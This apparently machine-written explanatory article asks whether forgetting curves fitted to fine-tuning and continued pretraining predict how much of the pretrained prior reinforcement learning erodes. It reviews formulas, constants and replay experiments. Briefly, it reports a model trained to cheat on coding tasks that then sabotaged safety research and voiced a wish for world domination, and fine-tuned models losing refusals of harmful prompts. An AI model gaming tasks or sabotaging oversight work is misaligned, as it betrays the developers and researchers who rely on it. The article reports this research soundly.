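# Extrapolating Forgetting Curves to Reinforcement-Learning Training Budgets

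## Forgetting curves and the question about reinforcement learning

A forgetting curve is a formula that predicts how much of its earlier ability or behaviour a language model loses as developers train it further on new data. The curve plots a measure of this loss against the amount of later training, such as the number of update steps. Researchers have fitted such curves to fine-tuning and continued pretraining. For example, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) fits forgetting with a shifted power law (one that adds a constant offset before applying a fixed exponent) in the number of update steps and the number of parameters that fine-tuning changes.

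The curves describe supervised training, in which a model imitates fixed text. Developers now put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own text and a score determines which outputs become more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, expects that share to keep growing. Whether the curves also hold for RL matters most to people who think a model's humanlike conduct comes from pretraining and worry that enough RL would wear it away. If the curves do hold, one could estimate in advance how much RL is too much.

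### What each stage of training computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a passage is the product of these next-token probabilities. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters would most improve some score. The stages of training differ in the score and the source of the text.

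Pretraining uses a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so each update makes the observed text slightly more probable. A model with only this training continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model's continuation names George W. Bush, then continues with internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

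Continued pretraining repeats the same calculation on new documents, often from one field. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math as examples, which are general models trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the calculation to a smaller set of prompts with chosen answers, and teaches the question-and-answer format. Lambert puts this stage at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open 2024 model.

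In all three stages the update comes from the probability of tokens that a fixed text supplies. In RL the text does not exist until the model writes it. The model receives a prompt and samples several completions, and a reward scores each completion as a whole. In RL from human feedback the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. In RL with verifiable rewards it comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The aim is to raise the expected reward

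$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\right],$$

where θ stands for the parameters, y for a completion, p_θ(y) for the probability that the model gives to it, and R(y) for its reward.

The reward itself does not depend on θ. Only the distribution that the completions come from does, so the gradient has to pass through the probabilities. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p makes this possible and yields the policy gradient:

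$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model and an action is a completion. Since log p_θ(y) is a sum over the tokens of y, the RL update contains the same kind of per-token gradient as the supervised update, but the model generates the tokens and a reward multiplies the gradient.

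Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward first. In one version that Lambert describes, the baseline for each completion is the average reward of the other completions to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The right answer gets the weight 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so the update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right, every weight is zero and the reward produces no update, however many tokens the model wrote. A supervised batch doesn't behave this way, because every token in it has the same positive weight.

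On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model being trained. The policy gradient formula strictly requires it, but practical algorithms relax this requirement slightly. According to Lambert, they commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling again.

### Cross-entropy, nats and KL divergence

Most forgetting curves require a measure of how far a model has moved from its base model, the model before the later training that may cause forgetting. Both models are probability distributions over text and are usually compared using cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

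The cross-entropy of a model Q against a distribution P is the average of −log Q(x) over outcomes x that come from P. The pretraining loss is a cross-entropy in which the training text plays the part of P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: an outcome to which the model gave a probability of 1/e, about 37%, costs one nat, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that remains after one subtracts P's own entropy, the cost that even a perfect copy of P would pay:

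$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. Forward KL is KL(base || trained), which averages over what the base model would write, and reverse KL is KL(trained || base), which averages over what the trained model writes.

A case with two outcomes shows how much the order matters. Suppose the base model answers a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and later training makes "yes" more and more probable. All values are in nats.

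| Trained model: yes / no | Cross-entropy to the base model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 2.308 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 3.454 | 2.761 | 0.685 |

As "no" disappears, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Reverse KL is an average over the trained model's outputs, which almost never include "no", so the missing answer barely affects it. When training adds a behaviour, reverse KL can be the larger of the two. If the base model answers "yes" 99% of the time and the trained model only 50%, reverse KL is 1.614 and forward KL is 0.637. Forward KL therefore responds most to behaviours the model has lost, and reverse KL to those it has gained. The distinction also applies to KL penalties, which subtract a multiple of the reverse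 KL from the reward in the RL objective.

Researchers measure forgetting in both of these ways and in others. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* uses the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model and the base model's predictions. Because the base model is the target, this cross-entropy equals forward KL plus a constant, 0.693 in the table, so the two rise together. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which is a similar idea.

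Harmon and colleagues instead count a test question as forgotten if the model got it right before the later training and wrong afterwards. They subtract the share expected by chance, since two models guessing at random on two-option questions would otherwise show 25% forgetting. The counts and the divergences can disagree. If a model's probability on the right answer to a two-option question falls from 90% to 60%, the forward KL is about 0.23 nats, but the model has forgotten nothing under a test that takes the likelier answer.

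### The pretrained prior, and why people want to keep it

The pretrained prior is the distribution over outputs that a model has from pretraining, together with the knowledge, habits and humanlike behaviour in it. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities someone holds before seeing new evidence, and Lambert uses it in this sense. Classic RL starts from a random network, but RL on a language model starts from one that already has many abilities. This strong prior is why the optimisation is held near its starting point.

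One rough picture, from the web essay *alignment and control* (2025), treats the pretrained model as an average over personas, the many kinds of writer and character that appear in its training text:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)\, dc.$$

Here x is the prompt, c is a persona, p(c | x) is the weight that the prompt gives to that persona, and p(y | x, c) is how that persona would reply. In this model, later training could shift the weights, so that one persona appears far more often than before, or it could damage the personas themselves. A shift in the weights would produce a large KL divergence even if a suitable prompt could still bring the other personas back. Harmon and colleagues similarly caution that, in their own counts, a question that a model now gets wrong may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has.

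The hope that the prior carries humanlike values rests on this picture. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that a network must simulate people to predict their text well, and that later training mostly refines one such character, the Assistant, within the range that pretraining supplied. Anthropic supports this with an experiment on its own model, Claude. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that desire did not appear when the instructions asked for the cheating. A model that infers what sort of character cheats unasked would plausibly respond this way, whereas one that had merely picked up a bad coding habit should not be so sensitive to whether the cheating was requested. The experiment supports the claim that training selects among characters, though it leaves open whether that remains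 true under much longer RL.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten openly available reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured language of "agency", and those built on Google's Gemma favoured language of "communion". The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the underlying pretrained models. Value biases can thus survive a round of fine-tuning, but fitting a reward model is much lighter training than a long RL run on the model that people use.

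Some writers are satisfied with what current models have inherited and expect the danger to come later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, begins by saying that most current language models are pretty well aligned. A commenter on the essay argues for optimism on the grounds that models reason "in human prior" and not with the utility functions of classical theory, so they need not resist correction as a calculating agent would. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* agrees that instruction-tuned models have reasonably good values, and places the highest risks in compute-intensive RL that takes a model beyond human demonstrations.

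The policy gradient shows the mechanism behind this fear. Its formula contains a reward and the model's own probabilities, but not the pretraining text. If a humanlike solution and a strange one earn the same reward, the reward does nothing to preserve the humanlike one. If the strange one succeeds more often, the update favours it. Anthropic raises this worry about its own account, saying that because pretraining teaches a model to simulate personas, longer and more intensive later training may leave the model less persona-like. It adds that the scale of such training already rose substantially during 2025.

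However, a model can keep its prior without keeping good values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) defines an "alignment prior" as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when asked to act as a given persona. Its experiments train models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and vary only the training text about AI systems, because many stories about treacherous machines might make models more likely to be treacherous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) addresses a related concern, that values introduced after pretraining may only weakly modify existing habits. If so, later RL might remove those values long before it changed the prior, and measurements of one would be a poor guide to the other.

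### From a fitted curve to a prediction about reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer plans to use as many tokens for RL as for pretraining. The budget ratio, the amount of RL divided by the amount of pretraining, is then 1 in tokens, but it could be quite different in floating-point operations or update steps, so the ratio always needs a unit. To predict from a forgetting curve how much of the pretrained prior the model would lose under this plan, one has to reason as follows.

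1. A curve fits the forgetting that supervised training causes. The fit belongs to particular models, a particular training method and a particular measure of loss. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), for instance, describes the typical fine-tuning set as data from a single domain, far from the data of the base model.

2. An RL budget has a place on the curve's horizontal axis. This takes an exchange rate between, say, a token that the model copies from a dataset and a token that it writes and gets a reward for. The rate would have to allow for on-policy data, for batches in which equal rewards cancel the update, and for any KL penalty.

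3. The curve holds far outside the range of budgets on which researchers fitted it. A formula that keeps rising and a formula that levels off can pass through the same measured points and differ enormously at a budget a thousand times larger.

4. The quantity on the vertical axis stands for the part of the prior that matters. People who fear the loss of humanlike values care about conduct, while the curves record a cross-entropy or a benchmark score.

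5. One can therefore read off the loss at any given budget ratio.

A stronger version of the conclusion claims that the pretrained prior is lost beyond some threshold budget ratio. Supporting that claim requires everything in the list, plus a feature in the curve, such as a bend or a ceiling, that distinguishes one budget from nearby budgets.

An excellent fit to supervised fine-tuning is no evidence about the exchange rate for RL, and a sound exchange rate would not show that cross-entropy tracks values. The sections below therefore examine each premise separately, beginning with the fits.

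## The curves fitted to fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Two published formulas predict forgetting from the size of a fine-tuning run. One was fitted to small adapters trained on a single chat model, and the forgetting it predicts levels off at large budgets. The other was fitted to full fine-tuning of models of several sizes, and the forgetting it predicts keeps rising. Experiments on continued pretraining use much larger budgets, but most provide measurements without a formula.

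### Adapters on one chat model

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* start from Llama 2 7B chat, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. It had already gone through instruction training, so the base model here is a finished assistant and not the raw product of pretraining. The fine-tuning method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a correction to them. For a weight matrix W the corrected matrix is

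$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where γ is a scaling factor and A and B are two thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the rank. If W has d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, the correction contains r(d₁ + d₂) trainable numbers. Raising r therefore raises the number of trained parameters while the starting model stays the same. The ranks ran from 8 to 256, which means about 20 million trained parameters at the bottom and 640 million at the top. (An appendix attaches the figure of 640 million to rank 8, but its count for rank 2,500 implies that the figure belongs to rank 256.)

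Half of the runs trained on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other half trained on news articles from September 2023, which Llama 2 could not have seen. Each run lasted 260 update steps, each on 32 sequences of up to 512 tokens, for a total of at most 4.3 million tokens. The fits leave out the first 50 steps, a warm-up period.

The experiment measured forgetting as cross-entropy to the base model on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Accuracy can hide a good deal of change in a model. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the base model got 54.1% right and a model fine-tuned on OpenOrca for 200 steps got 52.0%, but the two models chose the same answer only 67.2% of the time.

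The main result is a straight line between forgetting, L_f, and the loss on the fine-tuning data, L_ft:

$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}.$$

On OpenOrca the slope c is 1.73, so each 1-nat drop in fine-tuning loss came with 1.73 nats of additional forgetting. On the news articles the slope is 1.06. The line explains 94.5% of the variance in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles. Adapter size made little difference to this relationship. Larger adapters forgot more mainly because they learned more, and stopping early reduced forgetting mainly by reducing learning.

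To turn the line into a function of the training budget, one needs a formula for the fine-tuning loss. The paper borrows its shape from the scaling laws for pretraining. With P for the number of trained parameters and n for the number of update steps, it fits

$$L_{ft}(P,n) = c_{ft}\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{n}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} + s_{ft}.$$

Both terms in the bracket shrink as P and n grow, so the loss falls towards s_ft, a floor that stands for the part of the loss no amount of training can remove. This fit is very good, with an R² above 0.995 on both datasets. Substituting it into the line gives the forgetting curve:

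$$L_f(P,n) = L_{max} - k\left[\left(\frac{a_f}{P}\right)^{\alpha_f} + \left(\frac{b_f}{n}\right)^{\beta_f}\right]^{\rho}, \qquad L_{max} = s - c\,s_{ft}, \quad k = c\,c_{ft}.$$

The paper refits a, b, α and β to the forgetting data, marking them with the subscript f, and leaves the other constants unchanged. R² rises slightly, to 0.960 on OpenOrca and 0.977 on the news articles.

| Constant | OpenOrca | News |
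|---|---|---|
| Intercept of the line, s | 2.0481 | 3.1285 |
| Slope of the line, c | 1.7334 | 1.0615 |
| Floor of the fine-tuning loss, s_ft | 0.6126 | 1.9253 |
| a_f (parameters) | 388,000 | 11,000 |
| b_f (steps) | 23.6 | 97.8 |
| α_f | 0.0351 | 0.0458 |
| β_f | 0.1468 | 0.1044 |
| ρ | 7.6885 | 7.5996 |
| Implied ceiling, L_max | 0.986 | 1.085 |

The last row is calculated from the others. For the largest adapter on OpenOrca, the constants give a cross-entropy of 0.81 nats at step 50 and 0.92 at step 260, and it never exceeds 0.986, however long training continues. The paper calls its formula a shifted power law, but the curve saturates because the powers determine how far the cross-entropy remains below a ceiling.

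These values include the constant difference between cross-entropy and forward KL, which is also the value before any fine-tuning. The formula can't be used to calculate this constant, because as n approaches zero the bracket grows without limit and the predicted forgetting falls to minus infinity. The ceiling therefore includes the baseline, which has to be measured separately and subtracted to find how much the model has forgotten.

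The ceiling on forgetting follows from an assumed floor on the fine-tuning loss. If that loss can't fall below s_ft, and forgetting is a straight line in the loss, then forgetting can't rise above s − c·s_ft. No run reached the floor, and nobody observed forgetting stop. The floor is a constant estimated by fitting about 200 steps of training. Without it, the line allows much more forgetting. At a fine-tuning loss of zero, which a model can approach on its training data by memorising a small dataset, the line gives 2.05 nats for OpenOrca and 3.13 for the news articles, two to three times the ceiling. The paper limits its analysis to training before overfitting, where a floor is a reasonable assumption, but the ceiling is still an estimate of how well the model can learn the new data, converted to forgetting by the line.

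The same runs allow a rare comparison between the curve and the model's behavior. The paper tested the models on 50 harmful instructions drawn at random from the AdvBench collection and checked their responses by hand. The base model refused 32, the model with a rank-8 adapter trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither adapted model refused anything that the base model had accepted, so they lost 25% and 50% of its refusals, respectively.

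The fitted constants put these two models in the opposite order. At rank 8 and step 260, they give a cross-entropy of about 0.97 nats for the news model and 0.87 for the OpenOrca model. The news model also did worse on the ARC questions, which agrees with the curve. The paper's explanation for the refusal result is that OpenOrca teaches a model to follow instructions, and some of the instructions in the refusal test were harmful. Fifty prompts are a small sample, but a measure taken on encyclopedia text gave the wrong order for refusals, which are closer than encyclopedia text to what people mean by a model's values.

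### Model size, new data and replay

The LoRA experiment used one starting model. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, a paper by researchers at Apple, compares starting models of different sizes. The researchers pretrained five models of GPT-2's design, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on a large web corpus. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on twelve kinds of text, including arXiv papers, computer code, Enron emails and generated mathematics problems.

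The experiments covered five models, twelve text domains, five dataset sizes from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five levels of replay, for a total of 1,500 runs. Replay mixes earlier training data into later training; here, 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training examples came from the pretraining corpus.

Here forgetting is the rise in the model's loss on held-out pretraining text. For each domain the researchers fitted

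$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where L⁰_pt is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of unique tokens in the fine-tuning set, N is the number of parameters in the model and p is the replay share. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that differ between domains. The table gives them for six of the twelve, along with the factor by which 1% replay divides the middle term, which is (1 + 0.01B)^α.

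| Domain | α | β | A | B | Reduction from 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 239 | 287 | 2.0 times |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 1,544 | 2.4 times |
| arXiv | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1,523 | 544 | 4.0 times |
| GitHub (code) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 85 | 1,512 | 5.5 times |
| PG-19 (old books) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 218 | 368 | 3.5 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.74 | 0.44 | 389 | 9,135 | 28 times |

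This table gives the lowest and highest α and β across the twelve domains. Ten times as much new data multiplies the middle term by 10^β, which is 1.3 for Wikipedia and 3.0 for old books. A model ten times larger divides it by 10^α, which ranges from 2.1 to 6.5. For 30 million tokens of arXiv papers without replay, the constants give 0.62 nats of forgetting in the smallest model and 0.05 in the largest, before adding E. The researchers suggest that a small model has to give up capacity for old text to fit the new text, while a large one has room for both.

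This need not contradict the LoRA result, where more parameters meant more forgetting, because the two formulas count different parameters. The adapter formula counts the parameters that fine-tuning can change inside one fixed model, while N is the size of the whole model. Model size and the amount of pretraining text always increased together in the Apple runs, at about 100 tokens per parameter in the standard recipe, so the formula can't separate their benefits.

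The constant E is between 0.05 and 0.06 nats in every domain and has little to do with the new data. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate (the size of the update steps), which settles the model into a good position. Fine-tuning starts at a higher learning rate and undoes some of that. According to the researchers, even continued training on pure pretraining data would have this effect. A small part of the forgetting calculated with the formula is thus a side effect of the training schedule.

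The fits have an average relative error of 0.49%, which overstates their accuracy because the error is a fraction of the whole pretraining loss, most of which fine-tuning did not change. For a loss of 3 nats, 0.49% is 0.015 nats, about a quarter of E. Even a version of the formula that leaves out the starting loss has an error of only 1.05%. The formula still fits better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including one that adds separate terms for data and model size.

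The formula describes the model at the point in each run where validation loss on the new domain is lowest, before the model overfits and that loss rises again. This matters for extending the curve because the pretraining loss keeps rising through the whole run, so training past that point would cause more forgetting than the formula gives for the same D.

D also counts the tokens in the fine-tuning set, not the tokens the model processes. In one run with 1% replay, the minimum came after around 1,800 steps, each with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is 59 million tokens, about twice the largest fine-tuning set. The researchers put D in the numerator because a larger dataset takes longer to overfit, so the model trains for more steps before the minimum and drifts further.

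When β is above zero, the forgetting predicted by the formula grows without limit as the amount of new data D increases. A larger model or more replay lowers the curve but does not flatten it. With 1% replay on arXiv papers, forgetting is four times smaller at every D but still grows as D^0.30, so about a hundred times as much new data would bring it back to its level without replay. The prediction at RL budgets depends on how well this formula and the LoRA one hold outside their fitted ranges.

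### What replay does

Replay works here because mixing data is equivalent to mixing objectives. If a share p of the examples comes from the pretraining corpus, the model minimises

$$L_{mix} = (1-p)\,L_{ft} + p\,L_{pt},$$

so every rise in the pretraining loss now carries a small cost. One would expect a weight of 1% to have a small effect. The fitted values of B, from 263 to 9,135, show that it doesn't. The researchers' reading is that the pretrained features already suit the pretraining text, so it takes very little capacity to keep them. In the run with a minimum at 1,800 steps, 1% replay amounted to about 600,000 tokens of old text. The best validation loss on the new domain barely changed, although the model needed more steps to reach it.

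Replay text has to be varied enough to avoid overfitting. When the researchers trained the smallest model on a large fine-tuning set with only a fixed stock of pretraining tokens to replay, the model saw the same replay text many times and overfitted to it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

The timing of replay also matters. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, trained a model on a sequence of tasks and replayed examples from earlier tasks at intervals. On one sequence of fifteen tasks, with the same replay budget in each case, performance on old tasks dropped by an average of 2.8 points when replay was frequent at the start of each task and rarer later, 3.6 points when it was evenly spaced, and 7.8 points when it became more frequent over time. The Apple formula can't represent this difference because it assumes a constant mixture and describes replay with a single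 number, the share p.

### How memories fade during further training

Other studies insert specific information into training and track whether the model retains it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model whose intermediate checkpoints and training data are public, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted passages of invented facts into the batches, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. They then continued with ordinary pretraining text and tested the model on 1,800 sentences with a missing phrase.

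Their measure is retainability, the share of an initial gain that survives. If ℓ is the log probability that the model gives to the missing phrase, then

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{peak} + t) - \ell_{before}}{\ell(t_{peak}) - \ell_{before}},$$

where t_peak is the step soon after the last exposure at which the model knows the fact best. Suppose the log probability was −10 before the model saw the fact, −4 at the peak and −7 some steps later. Half of the gain has then gone, and R is 0.5.

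Chang and colleagues report that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps, both for exact wording and for paraphrases. Under a power law, forgetting never stops. The paper also emphasizes the step at which R reaches zero and the gain has disappeared. A pure power of t never reaches zero, so the law must include an offset or hold only over a limited range.

The rate of forgetting depended on the training conditions. Ten exposures to identical text produced a bigger gain than ten paraphrases, but the model also forgot it faster, and the two reached a similar level by step 2,000. Larger batches made facts last longer. In all these runs the later training used more text of the same kind as before, so a model forgets weakly learned facts even when nothing about its training changes. However, the invented facts had at most ten exposures, so these results are more informative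 about rare details in the pretrained prior than about habits of speech and conduct that recur throughout the training text.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if the model's top guess matched it. In their forgetting experiments, the memorised share of a special batch dropped quickly and then levelled off at a lower bound they call the forgetting baseline. Larger models had a higher baseline.

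The floor and the power law conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different measures. Retainability subtracts what the model could do before it saw the fact, while the count in Tirumala and colleagues includes the many tokens that are easy to guess from context. A model that had completely forgotten the special batch would still get those tokens right, and a larger model would get more of them right, so part of the baseline may be general skill at predicting text. The baseline is also the lowest value that the run reached, and no fitted formula supports treating it as a limit.

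The amount of earlier pretraining also affects the rate. In *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), Cao, Tang and colleagues taught 23 kinds of facts, one after another, to BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, and then repeated the cycle. Networks that started from random weights forgot each kind almost completely when trained on the next, and repetition hardly helped. Pretrained networks forgot at first but retained more with each cycle, and longer pretraining improved their retention.

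They also saw what they call memory collapse, in which performance on one kind of fact suddenly vanished, then recovered quickly after the model learned an unrelated kind. The facts were evidently still in the network when the model failed the test on them. A curve fitted through such a dip would overstate the permanent loss.

### Fast at first, then slow

*FOREVER* tracks how forgetting progresses while a model trains on a single task. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, on ten consecutive tasks and measured how fast the loss on earlier tasks rose during each block of 60 steps. The last column adds up their published rates.

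| Steps into the new task | Loss increase per step | Total increase so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.0023 | 0.14 |
| 60–120 | 0.0018 | 0.25 |
| 120–180 | 0.0010 | 0.31 |
| 180–240 | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| 240–300 | 0.0003 | 0.35 |

Feng and colleagues fitted no formula to these rates and used them only to justify their replay schedule. The rates don't look like a power law with a small exponent. If forgetting grew as the 0.3 power of the number of steps, the first 60 steps would account for 62% of the total at step 300. In the table they account for 39%, and the later rates fall faster than such a law allows. If each further block added 0.6 times as much forgetting as the block before it, as the last block did, the total would settle at about 0.38 nats. A saturating curve fits the data better, though the last two rates have only one significant digit.

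The same paper measures the size of each parameter update and finds that updates are large at the start of a task and shrink as the model masters it. Forgetting may therefore level off simply because learning slows. If so, the plateau would be specific to the task, and forgetting would increase again on a new one. For this reason, the paper argues that step count is a poor measure of training progress and uses the accumulated size of the updates instead. Different tasks reached the same accumulated size anywhere between about step 140 and step 180.

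### Continued pretraining on billions of tokens

The fine-tuning runs are tiny compared with pretraining. In the Apple experiments, the largest dataset was 0.6% of the pretraining text even for the smallest model. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, used much larger budgets. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then continued on mathematical text. One series of runs used 10 to 50 billion tokens of mathematics without replay, and another mixed 2 to 42 billion tokens of mathematics with 8 billion tokens of the original text. At 50 billion tokens, the budget ratio is 0.31 in tokens.

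The measure of forgetting was average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general language understanding and common sense. Accuracy declined gradually across the whole range of mathematics budgets, and the models with replay stayed above those without. Qi and colleagues fitted no formula, so the sweep gives no precise prediction for larger budgets. It does show that a model can train on new text amounting to nearly a third of its original token budget and lose general ability only gradually, at least when the new text is natural language written by people.

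They also checked whether replay helps with what comes next. Every model received the same supervised fine-tuning and then took a test of school mathematics problems:

| Continued pretraining (billions of tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.04% |
| 50 mathematics | 19.27% |
| 1.6 replay + 48.4 mathematics | 16.21% |
| 8 replay + 42 mathematics | 21.01% |
| 16 replay + 34 mathematics | 15.22% |

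Qi and colleagues conclude that a modest replay budget of around 5% works best. That budget, eight billion tokens, is 5% of the original pretraining text but 16% of the continued-pretraining mixture. The 1% in the Apple runs is a share of the mixture, so it is not on the same scale. A little replay also did worse here than none, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs and weakens the case for any exact optimum.

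### Where in the network the forgetting happens

None of these curves explains why a model forgets more when it trains on some kinds of text than on others. Han, Song and Park (2026) offer a partial answer in *A Deafening Silence*. They trained small open models on 40 million tokens of new text, mostly Korean, and then repeated each run with one group of parameters held at its pretrained values. If holding a group fixed removes 40% of the forgetting, they assign that group a 40% share.

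Much of the forgetting came from changes to the output embeddings, the vectors (one per token in the vocabulary) that the network compares with its internal state to score possible next tokens. Freezing the part of these embeddings that receives the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings without reducing what the model learned. Freezing the corresponding part of the input embeddings, or of the rest of the network, removed less than 3%.

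The mechanism follows from the training loss. If the network's internal state is h, the gradient for the output embedding w_t of token t is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\right)h,$$

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if t is the token y that actually came next and 0 otherwise. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text never gets the indicator. Every position in the new data therefore pushes its score down a little, and nothing pushes it back up.

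The pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, enlarges them. It divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, plus a small constant ε. When the gradient always points the same way, its average and its typical size are nearly equal, so the step is close to full size even when the gradient is small. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ with the default ε of 10⁻⁸ produces about 90% of a full step. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which would cut that step to 0.1% of full size. This removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, without using any old data.

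How much a model forgets depends heavily on which tokens the new data leaves out. The researchers measure this by the share of positions in old-domain test text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, an open research model, the share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting was 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats respectively. The order was the same in all three models tested this way, but forgetting is far from proportional to the share, and the researchers say the share doesn't predict amounts of forgetting across different models. When the new data used familiar vocabulary, as with English instructions, almost none of the forgetting in the Pythia models came from the output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 40% of the forgetting but also reduced learning somewhat.

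The LoRA runs attached adapters only to the attention and feed-forward layers, so the output embeddings did not change. When Han and colleagues trained a different model's output embeddings at the high learning rate that suits adapters, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. The LoRA curve's low ceiling therefore comes from a setup that rules out one of the main causes of forgetting.

The Apple runs trained every parameter, so missing vocabulary could cause forgetting. Mathematics problems, which use few distinct words, were highly prone to forgetting in these runs and had by far the largest B. Missing vocabulary is a plausible reason, and replay would help by bringing the absent tokens back as correct answers, but nobody has tested this there.

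Replay reduced forgetting less in the Korean experiments than the Apple constants would suggest. One percent of old text removed 28% of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38% in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, whereas the constants for even the least favourable Apple domain imply that this much replay halves the data-dependent part. Learning rate also has a large effect, but neither formula includes it. Pythia-160M forgot 1.4 nats over 40 million tokens at one learning rate and 3.1 nats over the same tokens at a rate ten times higher.

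Forgetting in these experiments was still growing at the end of the longest runs. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, it rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in one with 12 billion. Two points per model are too few to determine the shape of the curve, but a power law through them would have exponents of about 0.18 and 0.39, inside the range of β in the Apple fits.

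The table below shows how each curve behaves at the edge of its data. Only the LoRA and Apple rows use a formula whose constants allow predictions beyond that edge.

| Curve | Variable | Range | Limiting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*: cross-entropy to the base model | Update steps; adapter parameters | Steps 50–260; 20M–640M parameters | Ceiling at 0.99 nats (OpenOrca) or 1.08 (news), set by the assumed floor of the fine-tuning loss |
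| *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*: rise in pretraining loss | Unique new tokens; model size; replay share | 300K–30M tokens; 41M–1.27B parameters; 0–5% replay | Grows without limit, as D to a power between 0.10 and 0.48 |
| Chang and colleagues: share of a fact's gain that survives | Steps since the last exposure | About 2,000 steps; 1B and 7B models | Power-law decay with no plateau |
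| Tirumala and colleagues: share of tokens guessed correctly | Updates since the special batch | Mostly WikiText-103, about 103M tokens | Levels off at a floor that rises with model size; no formula |
| Feng and colleagues: rise in loss on earlier tasks | Steps into a new task | 0–300 steps; 0.6B model | Slows roughly eightfold, apparently towards a plateau; no formula |
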